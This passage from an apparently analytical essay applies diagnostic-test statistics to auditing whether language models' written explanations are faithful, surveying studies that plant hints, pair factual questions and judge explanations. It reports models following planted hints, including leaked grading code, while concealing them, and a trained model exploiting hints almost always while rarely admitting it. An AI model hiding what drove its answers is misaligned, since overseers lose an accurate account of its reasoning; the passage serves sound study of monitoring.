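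Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argued that it affects every theory of probability useful for guiding decisions, including theories that don't define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. On this approach, "the probability that this explanation is unfaithful" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that Qwen wrote it after an expert hint". Hájek conceded that this leaves open which conditional probability a person should act on.

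A common rule is to choose the narrowest population with reliable statistics, which here means the last row. But each further restriction, for example to chemistry questions, leaves fewer cases for estimating the rate. The narrowest possible population contains only the explanation in question. Its base rate is either zero or 100 percent, and the auditor is trying to find out which.

Broad statistics can't always substitute for narrow ones. If Young had published only the rates by model and by hint, the auditor would have seen 31.7 and 46.1 percent and had little reason to expect 75.8 percent for the combination. The overall rate also depends partly on the design of the experiment. If the cases had been split equally among the five hints, Sonnet's rate of unfaithful explanations would have been 36.7 percent instead of 30.3. The population also excludes about two thirds of the runs with a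 text hint, because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer in those runs.

### How much the auditor's purpose settles

One reply is that the decision an auditor has to make determines which definition and population she should use. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a doctor's suspicion, written in a patient's notes, can change a model's diagnosis without this influence appearing in the explanation. The relevant population is the explanations the model writes for this hospital's notes. An explanation counts as unfaithful if it omits or denies that the suspicion was decisive. The three-dots test doesn't measure this, and a keyword search would pass an explanation that mentions the suspicion but falsely denies its influence.

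Other purposes require other definitions. Barez and colleagues note that someone monitoring a model for malicious behaviour can benefit from its chain of thought even if the chain leaves out much of the computation, as long as it shows some sign of the intent. They also discuss the argument that a doctor who only wants to check a diagnosis may find a textbook justification helpful, even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data. They warn that this justification could lead her to trust the model too much on other patients.

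This reply removes much of the apparent conflict. Young's keyword detector and Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiment can both be right, because one concerns what the text mentions and the other whether the model used the text. The existence of several rates also doesn't make each of them arbitrary, because the number of these 10,276 explanations that mention the hint is the same whatever the auditor's purpose.

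Young recommends that researchers report a range, such as 69.7 to 82.6 percent faithful, instead of a single rate. The range is a useful warning, but it isn't a confidence interval, and the rate that matters for a particular purpose could lie outside it. An auditor who knows which definition she needs should use a classifier that applies it instead of averaging over several classifiers.

Knowing her purpose doesn't give the auditor a reliable classifier, however, as the disagreement between Sonnet and the three voting models shows. She would have to write her definition in enough detail for people to apply it consistently before she could estimate a base rate from their labels. She may have to do this even if she uses published benchmarks, because their notions of true faithfulness depend on particular tasks and constructions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*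 (2026) points out.

The purpose of the audit determines which population to use more clearly for a general policy than for a single case. If the hospital plans to accept every diagnosis whose explanation passes a test, the number of unfaithful explanations it accepts will depend partly on the average base rate across all the explanations it tests. But a doctor looking at one patient may notice that the notes include a senior colleague's strong opinion. The hospital's average then doesn't reflect what she knows about the case, and the purpose of the audit doesn't determine how far she should narrow the population.

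## How often unfaithful explanations have been found

Published rates of unfaithful explanations range from about 1 in 7,000 to nearly all. The models differ, but much of the spread comes from what researchers counted. Some counted only answers that followed a planted hint, others counted pairs of ordinary questions, and others used tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

### Planted hints in 2025

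Some of the highest rates come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The hints resembled those in Young's experiment and included a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer and a claim of unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. If an explanation is unfaithful when it omits a hint the model used, the base rates were 75 and 61 percent.

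These averages cover very different hints. For the group that included the unauthorised-access line, Claude mentioned the hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent, the reverse of their order in the averages. Unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

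Training can make nearly all of a model's explanations unfaithful in some settings. Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints in over 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time, so the base rate of unfaithful explanations in those scenarios was above 98 percent. Training on hard mathematics and coding problems made explanations more faithful at first, but the faithful share levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

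Anthropic's researchers cautioned that real tasks are not multiple-choice quizzes and seldom come with a hint. They also noted that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, which matters a great deal.

### A replication on thirty models

Anthropic later reported that this kind of test had stopped being useful. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report that a developer publishes alongside a model), it wrote that the model used the clues much less often, and in some settings "essentially not at all". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote a similar admission from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, that Anthropic had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They call this the vanishing signal problem. A test that depends on clues misleading the model yields no data once the clues stop doing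 so. In a summary of their paper, they say that the method no longer works.

That conclusion was premature. In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment with six kinds of hint on thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic, and all thirty still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, but far more often than "essentially not at all". The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. A user's opinion had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. But when a black square marked the right option in ten example questions and a wrong option in the real one, the model chose the marked option 24 percent of the time. Leaked grading code affected its answers far more than any other hint.

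The replication also separated correct hints from incorrect ones. Models followed correct hints more often, and their explanations were less faithful when the hint was correct. The median gap in faithfulness across the thirty models was 34 percentage points.

Part of this gap comes from false flags. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it, and a model that fails once sometimes succeeds on a second attempt with no help. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted, correct answer to 60 such questions, but would have given 15 of those answers without the hint. Its explanations for those 15 rightly leave out the hint. Of the other 45 explanations, 30 mention the hint and 15 omit it. A test that flags every omission flags 30 of the 60 explanations (50 percent), although only 15 (25 percent) are unfaithful. Anthropic's original scoring corrected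 for chance switches but treated them as evenly spread over the options, whereas here they concentrate on the correct one.

To remove these cases, the researchers asked each such question five times without the hint and dropped it if the model ever answered correctly, which eliminated about 41 percent of the data. The median gap fell from 34 to 19 points, but every model still had a gap. In a separate check, they counted any mention of the hint as enough, because an explanation that mentions a correct hint and also reasons correctly is hard to classify. The gap was then about 21 points. They didn't report the gap with both changes, which might be smaller still. The samples were also small. On one of the two question sets, all but one of the Claude models had between 14 and 63 usable questions each.

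If the gap is real, experiments with wrong hints will understate unfaithfulness wherever cues, such as a senior doctor's suspicion in a patient's notes, are usually right. If a model's base rate were 30 percent with wrong hints, a 19-point gap would put it at 49 percent with correct hints. Each case would do less harm because the answer would be right, but the explanation would still give the false impression that the model had independently confirmed the cue.

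### The figures for DeepSeek R1

In the replication, R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had found in 2025, and its explanations seemed far more faithful. To check whether the company hosting the model was responsible, the researchers ran some of the questions through another provider, and the results were consistent with those from the first. They did not find out why R1 followed hints less often.

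The choice of judge could explain at least part of the difference in faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.8 rated many more of R1's explanations faithful than the older Claude 3 Opus did on the same transcripts, and the older judge's figure was close to the published one. In one transcript, R1 was asked about an 87-year-old woman refusing insulin. The prompt contained grading code that accepted only B, seeking a court order for a guardian. R1 mentioned the code several times in its reasoning, wrote that it should not rely on it, and concluded that doctors should respect her refusal, which was option C. It then answered B, and its written answer cited her age and isolation but not the code.

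Claude Opus 4.8 labeled this faithful because the reasoning mentions the code and nothing else explains the switch to B. Claude 3 Opus labeled it unfaithful because the reasoning argues against using the code. A reader could work out what happened from the full reasoning but would be misled by the answer alone. Without trusted labels, nobody can tell which judge is more accurate overall, so the 61 percent base rate for R1 should carry little weight.

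The replication also has weaknesses. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the person in charge estimated about an 85 percent chance that all the basic conclusions were right. Developers show only a summary of the reasoning for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, and a summary may leave out a mention of the hint that appeared in the full text. This makes it harder to interpret the difference between GPT-5, which fairly often mentioned the hints it followed, and the later GPT-5.6 models, which rarely did, even though they followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates in the study.

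### Counting the answers that ignore a hint

The base rates above cover only answers that followed a hint. The base rate among all answers to prompts with a hint is the share that follow the hint multiplied by the share of those that conceal it.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave each of eleven models 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, with a wrong answer planted in a metadata tag. They calculated the share of all answers that followed the tag without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often the model chose the same option with no tag present. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

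How often a model follows hints is a poor predictor of how often it conceals them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the tag most often but ranked in the middle of the group for concealing it, while GPT-5.5 concealed it most often and followed it only moderately often.

During a model's training, the base rate of unfaithful explanations can fall among all answers while rising among answers that followed the hint. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model followed the hint on 19 percent of prompts and concealed it in 43 percent of those cases. After all its training, it followed the hint on 10 percent of prompts and concealed it in 51 percent of those cases. Unfaithful explanations therefore fell from roughly 8 percent of all prompts to 5 percent.

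### Ordinary questions without a planted cue

The best evidence on prompts without hints comes from the paired questions described earlier, which reverse a comparison between X and Y. In the latest version of their paper, Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs about books, films, places, historical figures and similar subjects, and collected ten answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of pairs that met their three conditions for unfaithfulness.

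| Developer | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku 7.42%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 0.45%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.84%, or 0.04% with a short thinking budget and 0.25% with a long one |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 13.49%; GPT-4o (August 2024) 0.37%; ChatGPT-4o 0.49% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 6.54%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.17%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14% |
| DeepSeek | V3 1.23%; R1 0.37% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) 3.25%; Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 2.09% |
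| Alibaba | Qwen 32B 4.50% |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, even allowing for sampling error. Two models from the same developer can have very different rates, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o do. A newer version can also have a higher rate than an older one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had four times the rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although the two were about equally accurate on these questions.

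Thinking reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured rate of unfaithful explanations almost to zero, but partly because the model declined to answer some questions, which lowers the rate. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it answered "unknown" at least once on 27 percent of the questions, compared with 6.5 percent with 64,000 tokens. With the larger budget, it sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or No on questions it had declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller one.

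The test also produced false positives. In earlier versions of the paper, the rates ran from 3.2 to 19.6 percent, and they fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions. One of them then checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2 percent still ambiguous, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 4.3 percent. The 2 percent figure is higher than the measured rate of unfaithfulness in nine of the sixteen rows of results. An ambiguous pair is flagged only if the model's answers also meet the three conditions, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of these flags, but it could for the models with the lowest rates.

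Chance accounts for some flags too. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 answers per question for the flagged pairs of eight models with low rates, 77 percent of the pairs stayed flagged on average. They resampled only flagged pairs, so they couldn't tell how many others had gone unflagged by chance. Because the test can also miss unfaithful pairs, the published rates are neither upper nor lower bounds. They are also rates per pair, so an auditor can't convert them directly into a share of explanations.

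The same researchers found much higher rates in hard mathematics, where they used a different definition of unfaithfulness. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, kept only the correct answers, and looked for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that after "careful examination" no solutions exist for any n of 2 or more. Models without thinking took such shortcuts 17 percentage points more often than thinking models. When the researchers repeated problems on which they had confirmed a shortcut, it recurred in 65 percent of answers, against a baseline of 18.8 percent. Such unfaithfulness evidently clusters on particular problems, so the base rate depends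 on which problems users bring.

### Real conversations

Factual comparisons and competition problems differ greatly from what most people ask. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used prompts drawn mostly from real user conversations. Their procedure, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and another language model reads them and picks out an unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures which edits change how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge reviews the evidence.

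This procedure finds unfaithful explanations that no one planted. A user asked for a story about two programmes from a list of 14, and Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its chain of thought said that the programme had been a big hit, but didn't mention that it was first on the list. When the investigator moved the programme to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position mattered far more than its fame.

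The number of such cases found with CHIVE can't serve as a base rate, because the procedure covers only behaviour that seems strange. Strange behaviour may be more likely than normal behaviour to have a cause that the model leaves out, which would make the rate among CHIVE's cases too high. But a model may also choose the first item on a list because it comes first, in thousands of conversations where the choice looks sensible, and these wouldn't be investigated. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim a rate and leave a systematic study to future work.

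The main obstacle to studying a random sample of responses is probably deciding what to investigate, not cost. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, so 1,000 responses would cost no more than about 2,000 dollars. When a response is found by screening, there is already a specific question to investigate, such as why the model always picks this programme. A random response to a random prompt doesn't come with one, so researchers would have to decide in advance which features of an answer need explaining and how large an unmentioned influence must be for an explanation to count as unfaithful.

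### Explanations that lead to wrong predictions

Mayne and colleagues avoid planted hints by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and other people, taken mostly from standard datasets, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanations eliminate:

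gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain would be 9 of the 30 points left to gain, or 30 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so explanations helped for every model.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again.

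Among the ten models whose rates the paper lists, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. The larger recent models were all between about 6 and 9 percent, so this measure separates models much less than the paired questions do. In income predictions, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, while a difference in sex or race had no effect.

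This measures severe failures, since an explanation that misleads only three of the five predictors doesn't count. But it may also count some faithful explanations as failures. The researchers took a single answer from each model for each case, so a model whose answers vary between yes and no could contradict an accurate account of its first decision by chance. Results from these short, structured cases also may not apply to open-ended conversations. When Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar exercise on the unusual behaviours that CHIVE had found, explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors.

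### Tasks that require written reasoning

A metadata tag or a professor's opinion states the answer directly, so a model can use it without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested clues that take work to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, chose mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had failed in all of ten attempts. It then added clues, such as a programmer's note giving the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that then answered correctly must have used the clue.

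Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without written reasoning, METR found three (0.014 percent) in which an explanation was plausibly unfaithful, and it wasn't certain of those. If the runs were independent, the upper 95 percent limit on this rate would be about 0.04 percent, but many runs shared the same clue, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Under METR's lenient definition, an explanation was faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. A model could say the numbers came from a dream and still pass if it showed the arithmetic. When METR required the explanation to acknowledge the clue, as Anthropic had, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. So the result under the lenient definition supports a claim about whether a reader can see the relevant reasoning, but not the claim that models admit where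 an answer came from.

The count of three also leaves out any cases missed by the language model that screened the runs, because people reviewed the explanations it flagged but apparently not those it passed. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. METR acknowledged that this prompt might have made the models mention clues unusually often.

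METR also built a detector for whether a model used a clue, with a sensitivity of 99.3 percent and a specificity of 96.2 percent. These figures don't belong in the PPV formula for unfaithfulness, because an explanation containing "I took this from the note" is a positive case for the detector even though it is faithful. If 2 percent of runs used a clue, 35 percent of the detector's flags would be right about clue use. If those clues also needed written reasoning, almost none of the flagged explanations would be unfaithful by METR's lenient definition. The detector is still useful for catching cheating, since it caught about 99 percent of clue use even for trivial clues that the explanations often left out.

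Dhoot and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on their eleven models. Besides the simple metadata tag, they used complex hints that a model had to decode, such as "(X + D) mod 4", with letters numbered from A = 0. That gives (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, so the hint points to C. For most models, the rate of following complex hints and concealing it was close to the no-hint baseline. GPT-5.5's rate was 38 points above the baseline with the simple hint and 5 points above it with complex hints.

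The exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points. Its figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the model received a different complex hint, in which the result of the arithmetic was a position in a scrambled list of letters. This model may be able to decode hints silently, or this kind of hint may be easier to conceal. It's also unclear from the experiment whether the other models couldn't decode the hints silently or were less inclined to follow a wrong answer once they had to work it out.

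An auditor can't tell from the task alone whether a model needs written reasoning. Most of the models needed it to decode a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points of accuracy from it. As models learn to do more without writing, a task that this argument once showed to be safe may no longer be safe. Necessity isn't the only factor, though, because even when a model could have decoded the hint without writing, it followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30 percent of the time.

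### Which base rates an auditor can defend

The table compares the measurements. The percentages for Anthropic are the shares of explanations that didn't mention the hint.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What made an explanation unfaithful | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answers that used a planted hint | Not mentioning the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; DeepSeek R1 | 75%; 61% |
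| Replication on thirty models | Answers that switched to a planted hint | Not mentioning the hint or not relying on it openly | Ten Claude models and twenty others | Median 34 points higher for correct hints than for incorrect ones; 19 after re-asking |
| Dhoot and colleagues, simple hint | All answers, less the no-hint baseline | Not acknowledging the hint | Eleven models | 3% to 38% |
| Dhoot and colleagues, complex hint | All answers, less the no-hint baseline | Not showing the decoding | Eleven models | Up to 5% for ten models; 17% for Qwen3.5-122B, with a different hint |
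| Arcuschin and colleagues | 4,834 pairs of factual questions | Contradictory answers that fit a general lean towards Yes or No | Fifteen frontier models and one pretrained model | 0.04% to 13.49% |
| Mayne and colleagues | 7,000 pairs of similar cases | Leading all five predictors to the wrong answer | Ten of the 18 models tested | 5.8% to 15.1% |
| METR | 21,272 runs with clues that need written reasoning | Neither acknowledging the clue nor showing the steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B | 0.014% |

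For answers that followed a simple hint, an auditor can defend a base rate from about 10 to 75 percent, since Young's rates for individual open models ran from 10 to 60 percent. Over this range, the earlier illustrative test, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, would have a PPV between 47 and 96 percent. If she checks all answers to prompts that contain such a hint, including answers that ignored it, the base rate is about 3 to 38 percent and the PPV is between 20 and 83 percent. Both base-rate ranges are wide because they cover many models, so an auditor who knows which model she is checking should start from that model's figure.

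Unfaithful explanations are much less common without a planted hint. For factual comparisons, a defensible rate for most of the larger models tested is up to about 2 percent of pairs, and at 2 percent only 14 percent of the test's flags would be right. For a small model such as GPT-4o-mini, the rate is closer to 13 percent, and slightly more than half of the flags would be right. For yes-or-no decisions about people, a defensible estimate is that 6 to 15 percent of explanations are severely misleading, in which case 34 to 59 percent of flags would be right. Where a task demonstrably requires the model to write out its reasoning, and the auditor cares only whether the steps are visible, the rate may be below 0.05 percent. At that level, fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be right. These shares of correct flags all assume that the test's error rates are the same in every population.

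None of these ranges stays valid when a developer replaces the model. The rate for paired questions fell from 6.54 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but quadrupled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The illustrative test's PPV would be 36 percent at the Gemini 1.5 Pro rate and about 1 percent at the Gemini 2.5 Pro rate.

There is no published rate for everyday conversations, which make up much of how people use these models. An auditor could borrow the rate for factual comparisons or the one for decisions about people, but she would have little reason to prefer either, and her PPV could differ severalfold depending on her choice. She would do better to label a random sample of the explanations she is auditing.

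## Whether a test's error rates hold in a new population

The calculations so far changed the base rate but kept the test's sensitivity and specificity the same. Medical textbooks often allow this. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the two rates are, for practical purposes, "inherently stable". *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for developers of medical tests, says the rates carry over if the reference standard (the source of the labels treated as true) is the same and the settings and populations are similar. An auditor who takes a faithfulness test from a benchmark to a hospital can't count on either condition.

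### A shift in the base rate and a spectrum effect

In a pure base-rate shift, the share of unfaithful explanations changes, but the unfaithful and faithful explanations are each of the same kinds as before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same, so the auditor only has to put the new base rate into the PPV formula.

In a spectrum effect, the kinds of explanation change as well. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of unfaithful explanations that skip steps, but only 30 percent of those that argue smoothly for a hinted answer. Its overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

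sensitivity = 0.90 × share that skip steps + 0.30 × share that argue smoothly

If three quarters of the unfaithful explanations skip steps, the sensitivity is 75 percent. If only a quarter do, it is 45 percent, even though the test detects each kind as well as before. Specificity is likewise an average over the kinds of faithful explanation.

The two changes often happen together, because whatever makes unfaithful explanations more common may also change what they look like. On the logic questions in FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues found that 18 percent of explanations were unfaithful for easy questions and 38 percent for hard ones. They think easy questions lead models to rationalise post hoc, while hard ones lead them to skip steps or contradict themselves. If so, an auditor who moves from easy to hard questions would see different kinds of unfaithful explanations as well as more of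 them.

### Evidence from medical tests

Doctors have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a test will look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients. Their examples were two blood tests, the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests, which had raised early hopes and then disappointed. They also warned that a test can look too good if the people who read it and those who establish the true diagnosis don't work independently.

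Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) show in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that borderline cases explain much of the spectrum effect. Doctors define many diseases by a cut-off on a continuous trait, such as a fasting glucose level of 7.0 millimoles per litre for diabetes. Every measurement contains some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people whose true value is close to the cut-off, and it makes more mistakes in a population with many such people. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20 percent of people had the disease. When everyone's values clustered around a single average, the test had a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. When the sick and the healthy formed separate clusters, the figures were 98 and 99 percent. The base rate was the same in both populations, so the whole difference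 was a spectrum effect.

In their worked example, a doctor wants to test patients with respiratory symptoms for bacterial infection, which about 10 percent of them have. One study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent. Another tested the general population and reported a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. The doctor would calculate a PPV of 78 percent from the first study and 50 percent from the second.

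The example is invented, but Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of real tests. In about a third of the meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with the prevalence of the disease. The changes ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point that prevalence rose, while sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. Prevalence can't cause this by itself, because researchers measure sensitivity only in people who have the disease and specificity only in people who don't. Something else, such as which patients doctors refer for testing, has to affect both prevalence and the test's accuracy.

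Nobody has shown that faithfulness tests follow the same pattern, but if they did, the pattern would help an auditor whose base rate is lower than the benchmark's. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent at a base rate of 33 percent. If both stayed the same at a base rate of 2 percent, the PPV would be 14 percent. If specificity instead rose by 0.1 points for each point the base rate fell, it would reach 93 percent and the PPV would be 19 percent.

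Explanations probably have borderline cases too. A planted hint may determine a model's answer, or it may only change the answer of a model that was already close to choosing the hinted one. A benchmark of only decisive hints would leave out these borderline cases, on which a test is more likely to err.

### How annotators labelled FaithCoT-Bench

The best evidence on whether error rates carry over for explanations comes from FaithCoT-Bench, a set of explanations labelled by experts. Shen and colleagues collected explanations from four models for 378 questions. Two experts labelled every explanation independently, recording how confident they were and, if they thought an explanation unfaithful, the reason and the steps responsible. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement,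 measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), was between 81.0 and 97.2 out of 100, depending on the subject.

This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two people who have discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve will naturally agree on the rest. Discarding those cases also narrowed the spectrum of cases, a problem Ransohoff and Feinstein warned about. An auditor can't discard the explanations she finds hard to judge, so the tests may do worse for her than on the benchmark.

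The annotators had no access to the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness and settled on eight. The most common were skipping a necessary step (24 percent) and arguing at length for the chosen option while neglecting the others (20 percent). One question asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it didn't originally stand for anything. The annotators labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without an explanation, though it is hard to find any reversal in the steps the paper prints. Even a real reversal would show only that the text is flawed, because a model that changed its mind for no good reason would write the same thing if it reported its reasoning accurately.

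### Right answers and wrong answers

In their 2026 reanalysis, Angdembay and colleagues used a later release of the benchmark, which had revised labels, and split it by whether the model had answered correctly. Explanations were unfaithful for 233 of the 514 wrong answers (45 percent) and 107 of the 789 right answers (14 percent).

If only the base rate differed between right and wrong answers, a test would separate faithful from unfaithful explanations equally well in both groups. The GPT-4o-mini judge separated them better on right answers, with an AUROC of 0.830 compared with 0.679 on wrong ones, and the 95 percent intervals (0.786 to 0.872 and 0.633 to 0.721) don't overlap. How well it separated them also depended on the subject of the question.

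| Subject | AUROC on right answers | AUROC on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| Logic | 0.799 | 0.624 |
| Commonly misunderstood facts | 0.724 | 0.604 |
| Biology | 0.714 | 0.636 |

Biology questions accounted for 29 percent of the wrong answers but only 1.5 percent of the right ones, which explains part of the overall drop. The judge still did worse on wrong answers within every subject, though only slightly in algebra. The biology figure for right answers is based on only about a dozen explanations. An auditor who measured this judge on algebra and then used it on biology would greatly overestimate how well it works, whether or not she knew which answers were right.

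Angdembay and colleagues tested four families of methods that take less compute, including step removal and a check of whether each step follows from the earlier ones. On right answers, three signals reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.67, two of them only after the researchers reversed the scores. On wrong answers, none did detectably better than chance, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest ability.

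Results for the whole benchmark don't show this failure, because a test can do well there just by detecting wrong answers. A rule that flags every wrong answer and passes every right one, without looking at the explanation, would catch 233 of the 340 unfaithful explanations (69 percent) and pass 682 of the 963 faithful ones (71 percent). Its AUROC is about 0.70, and of all the methods in the reanalysis, only the judge did better, with 0.782.

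The rule's error rates would change with a more accurate model. In the benchmark, 61 percent of answers were right. Suppose a better model gets 90 percent right, while the base rates of unfaithful explanations stay at 45 percent for wrong answers and 14 percent for right ones. The rule's sensitivity would fall from 69 to 27 percent, and its specificity would rise from 71 to 93 percent. Sensitivity will also fall and specificity rise for any test that partly detects wrong answers. This includes the judge, which rated the explanation for a wrong answer as more suspicious than the explanation for a right answer 68 percent of the time.

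The labels may exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and people who know an answer is wrong may read its explanation with more suspicion.

### Why step removal scored below chance

Angdembay and colleagues applied step removal as intended, treating a low score as a sign of unfaithfulness, to 633 explanations from the benchmark's two open models. Its AUROC was 0.349, well below chance. It was 0.333 on right answers and 0.470 on wrong answers, and they couldn't distinguish the latter from chance.

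The difference between the two groups fits the paper's account that a model which has really solved a problem can redo whatever the tester deletes. When the model got the answer wrong, it had no correct solution to use in redoing the deleted part, and faithful and unfaithful explanations scored almost the same, averaging 0.371 and 0.397.

If the method is reversed, so that a high score counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, its AUROC is 0.667 on right answers but only 0.530 on wrong ones. Over all answers, the reversed method's AUROC is about 0.71 for one of the two models and 0.57 for the other. On problems that a model can't solve without writing out its steps, the original direction might be the correct one. An auditor would therefore have to know whether a high score indicates faithfulness or unfaithfulness in her own population before she could use the method.

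### A weaker test with a higher PPV

Angdembay and colleagues report AUROCs for the judge but no sensitivity or specificity at a cut-off, so a PPV requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. In the following illustration, the suspicion scores of faithful and unfaithful explanations have normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

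AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

An AUROC of 0.679 gives d = 0.66, and 0.830 gives d = 1.35. A cut-off with a specificity of 0.90 is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for faithful explanations, so:

sensitivity = Φ(d − 1.28)

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45% | 14% |
| AUROC | 0.679 | 0.830 |
| Specificity (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 2.7 | 5.3 |
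| PPV | 69% | 45% |
| NPV | 60% | 92% |

The judge is much weaker on wrong answers, but its flags there are right more often because unfaithful explanations are more than three times as common. Comparing only the two PPVs would therefore wrongly suggest that the judge works better on wrong answers. The weakness shows in its passes. A pass lowers the chance that an explanation is unfaithful only from 45 to 40 percent on wrong answers, but roughly halves it on right answers, from 14 to 8 percent.

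Suppose an auditor measured the judge's error rates on right answers and applied them to wrong answers, updating only the base rate. She would expect a PPV of 81 percent and an NPV of 70 percent, but the true figures in the illustration are 69 and 60 percent.

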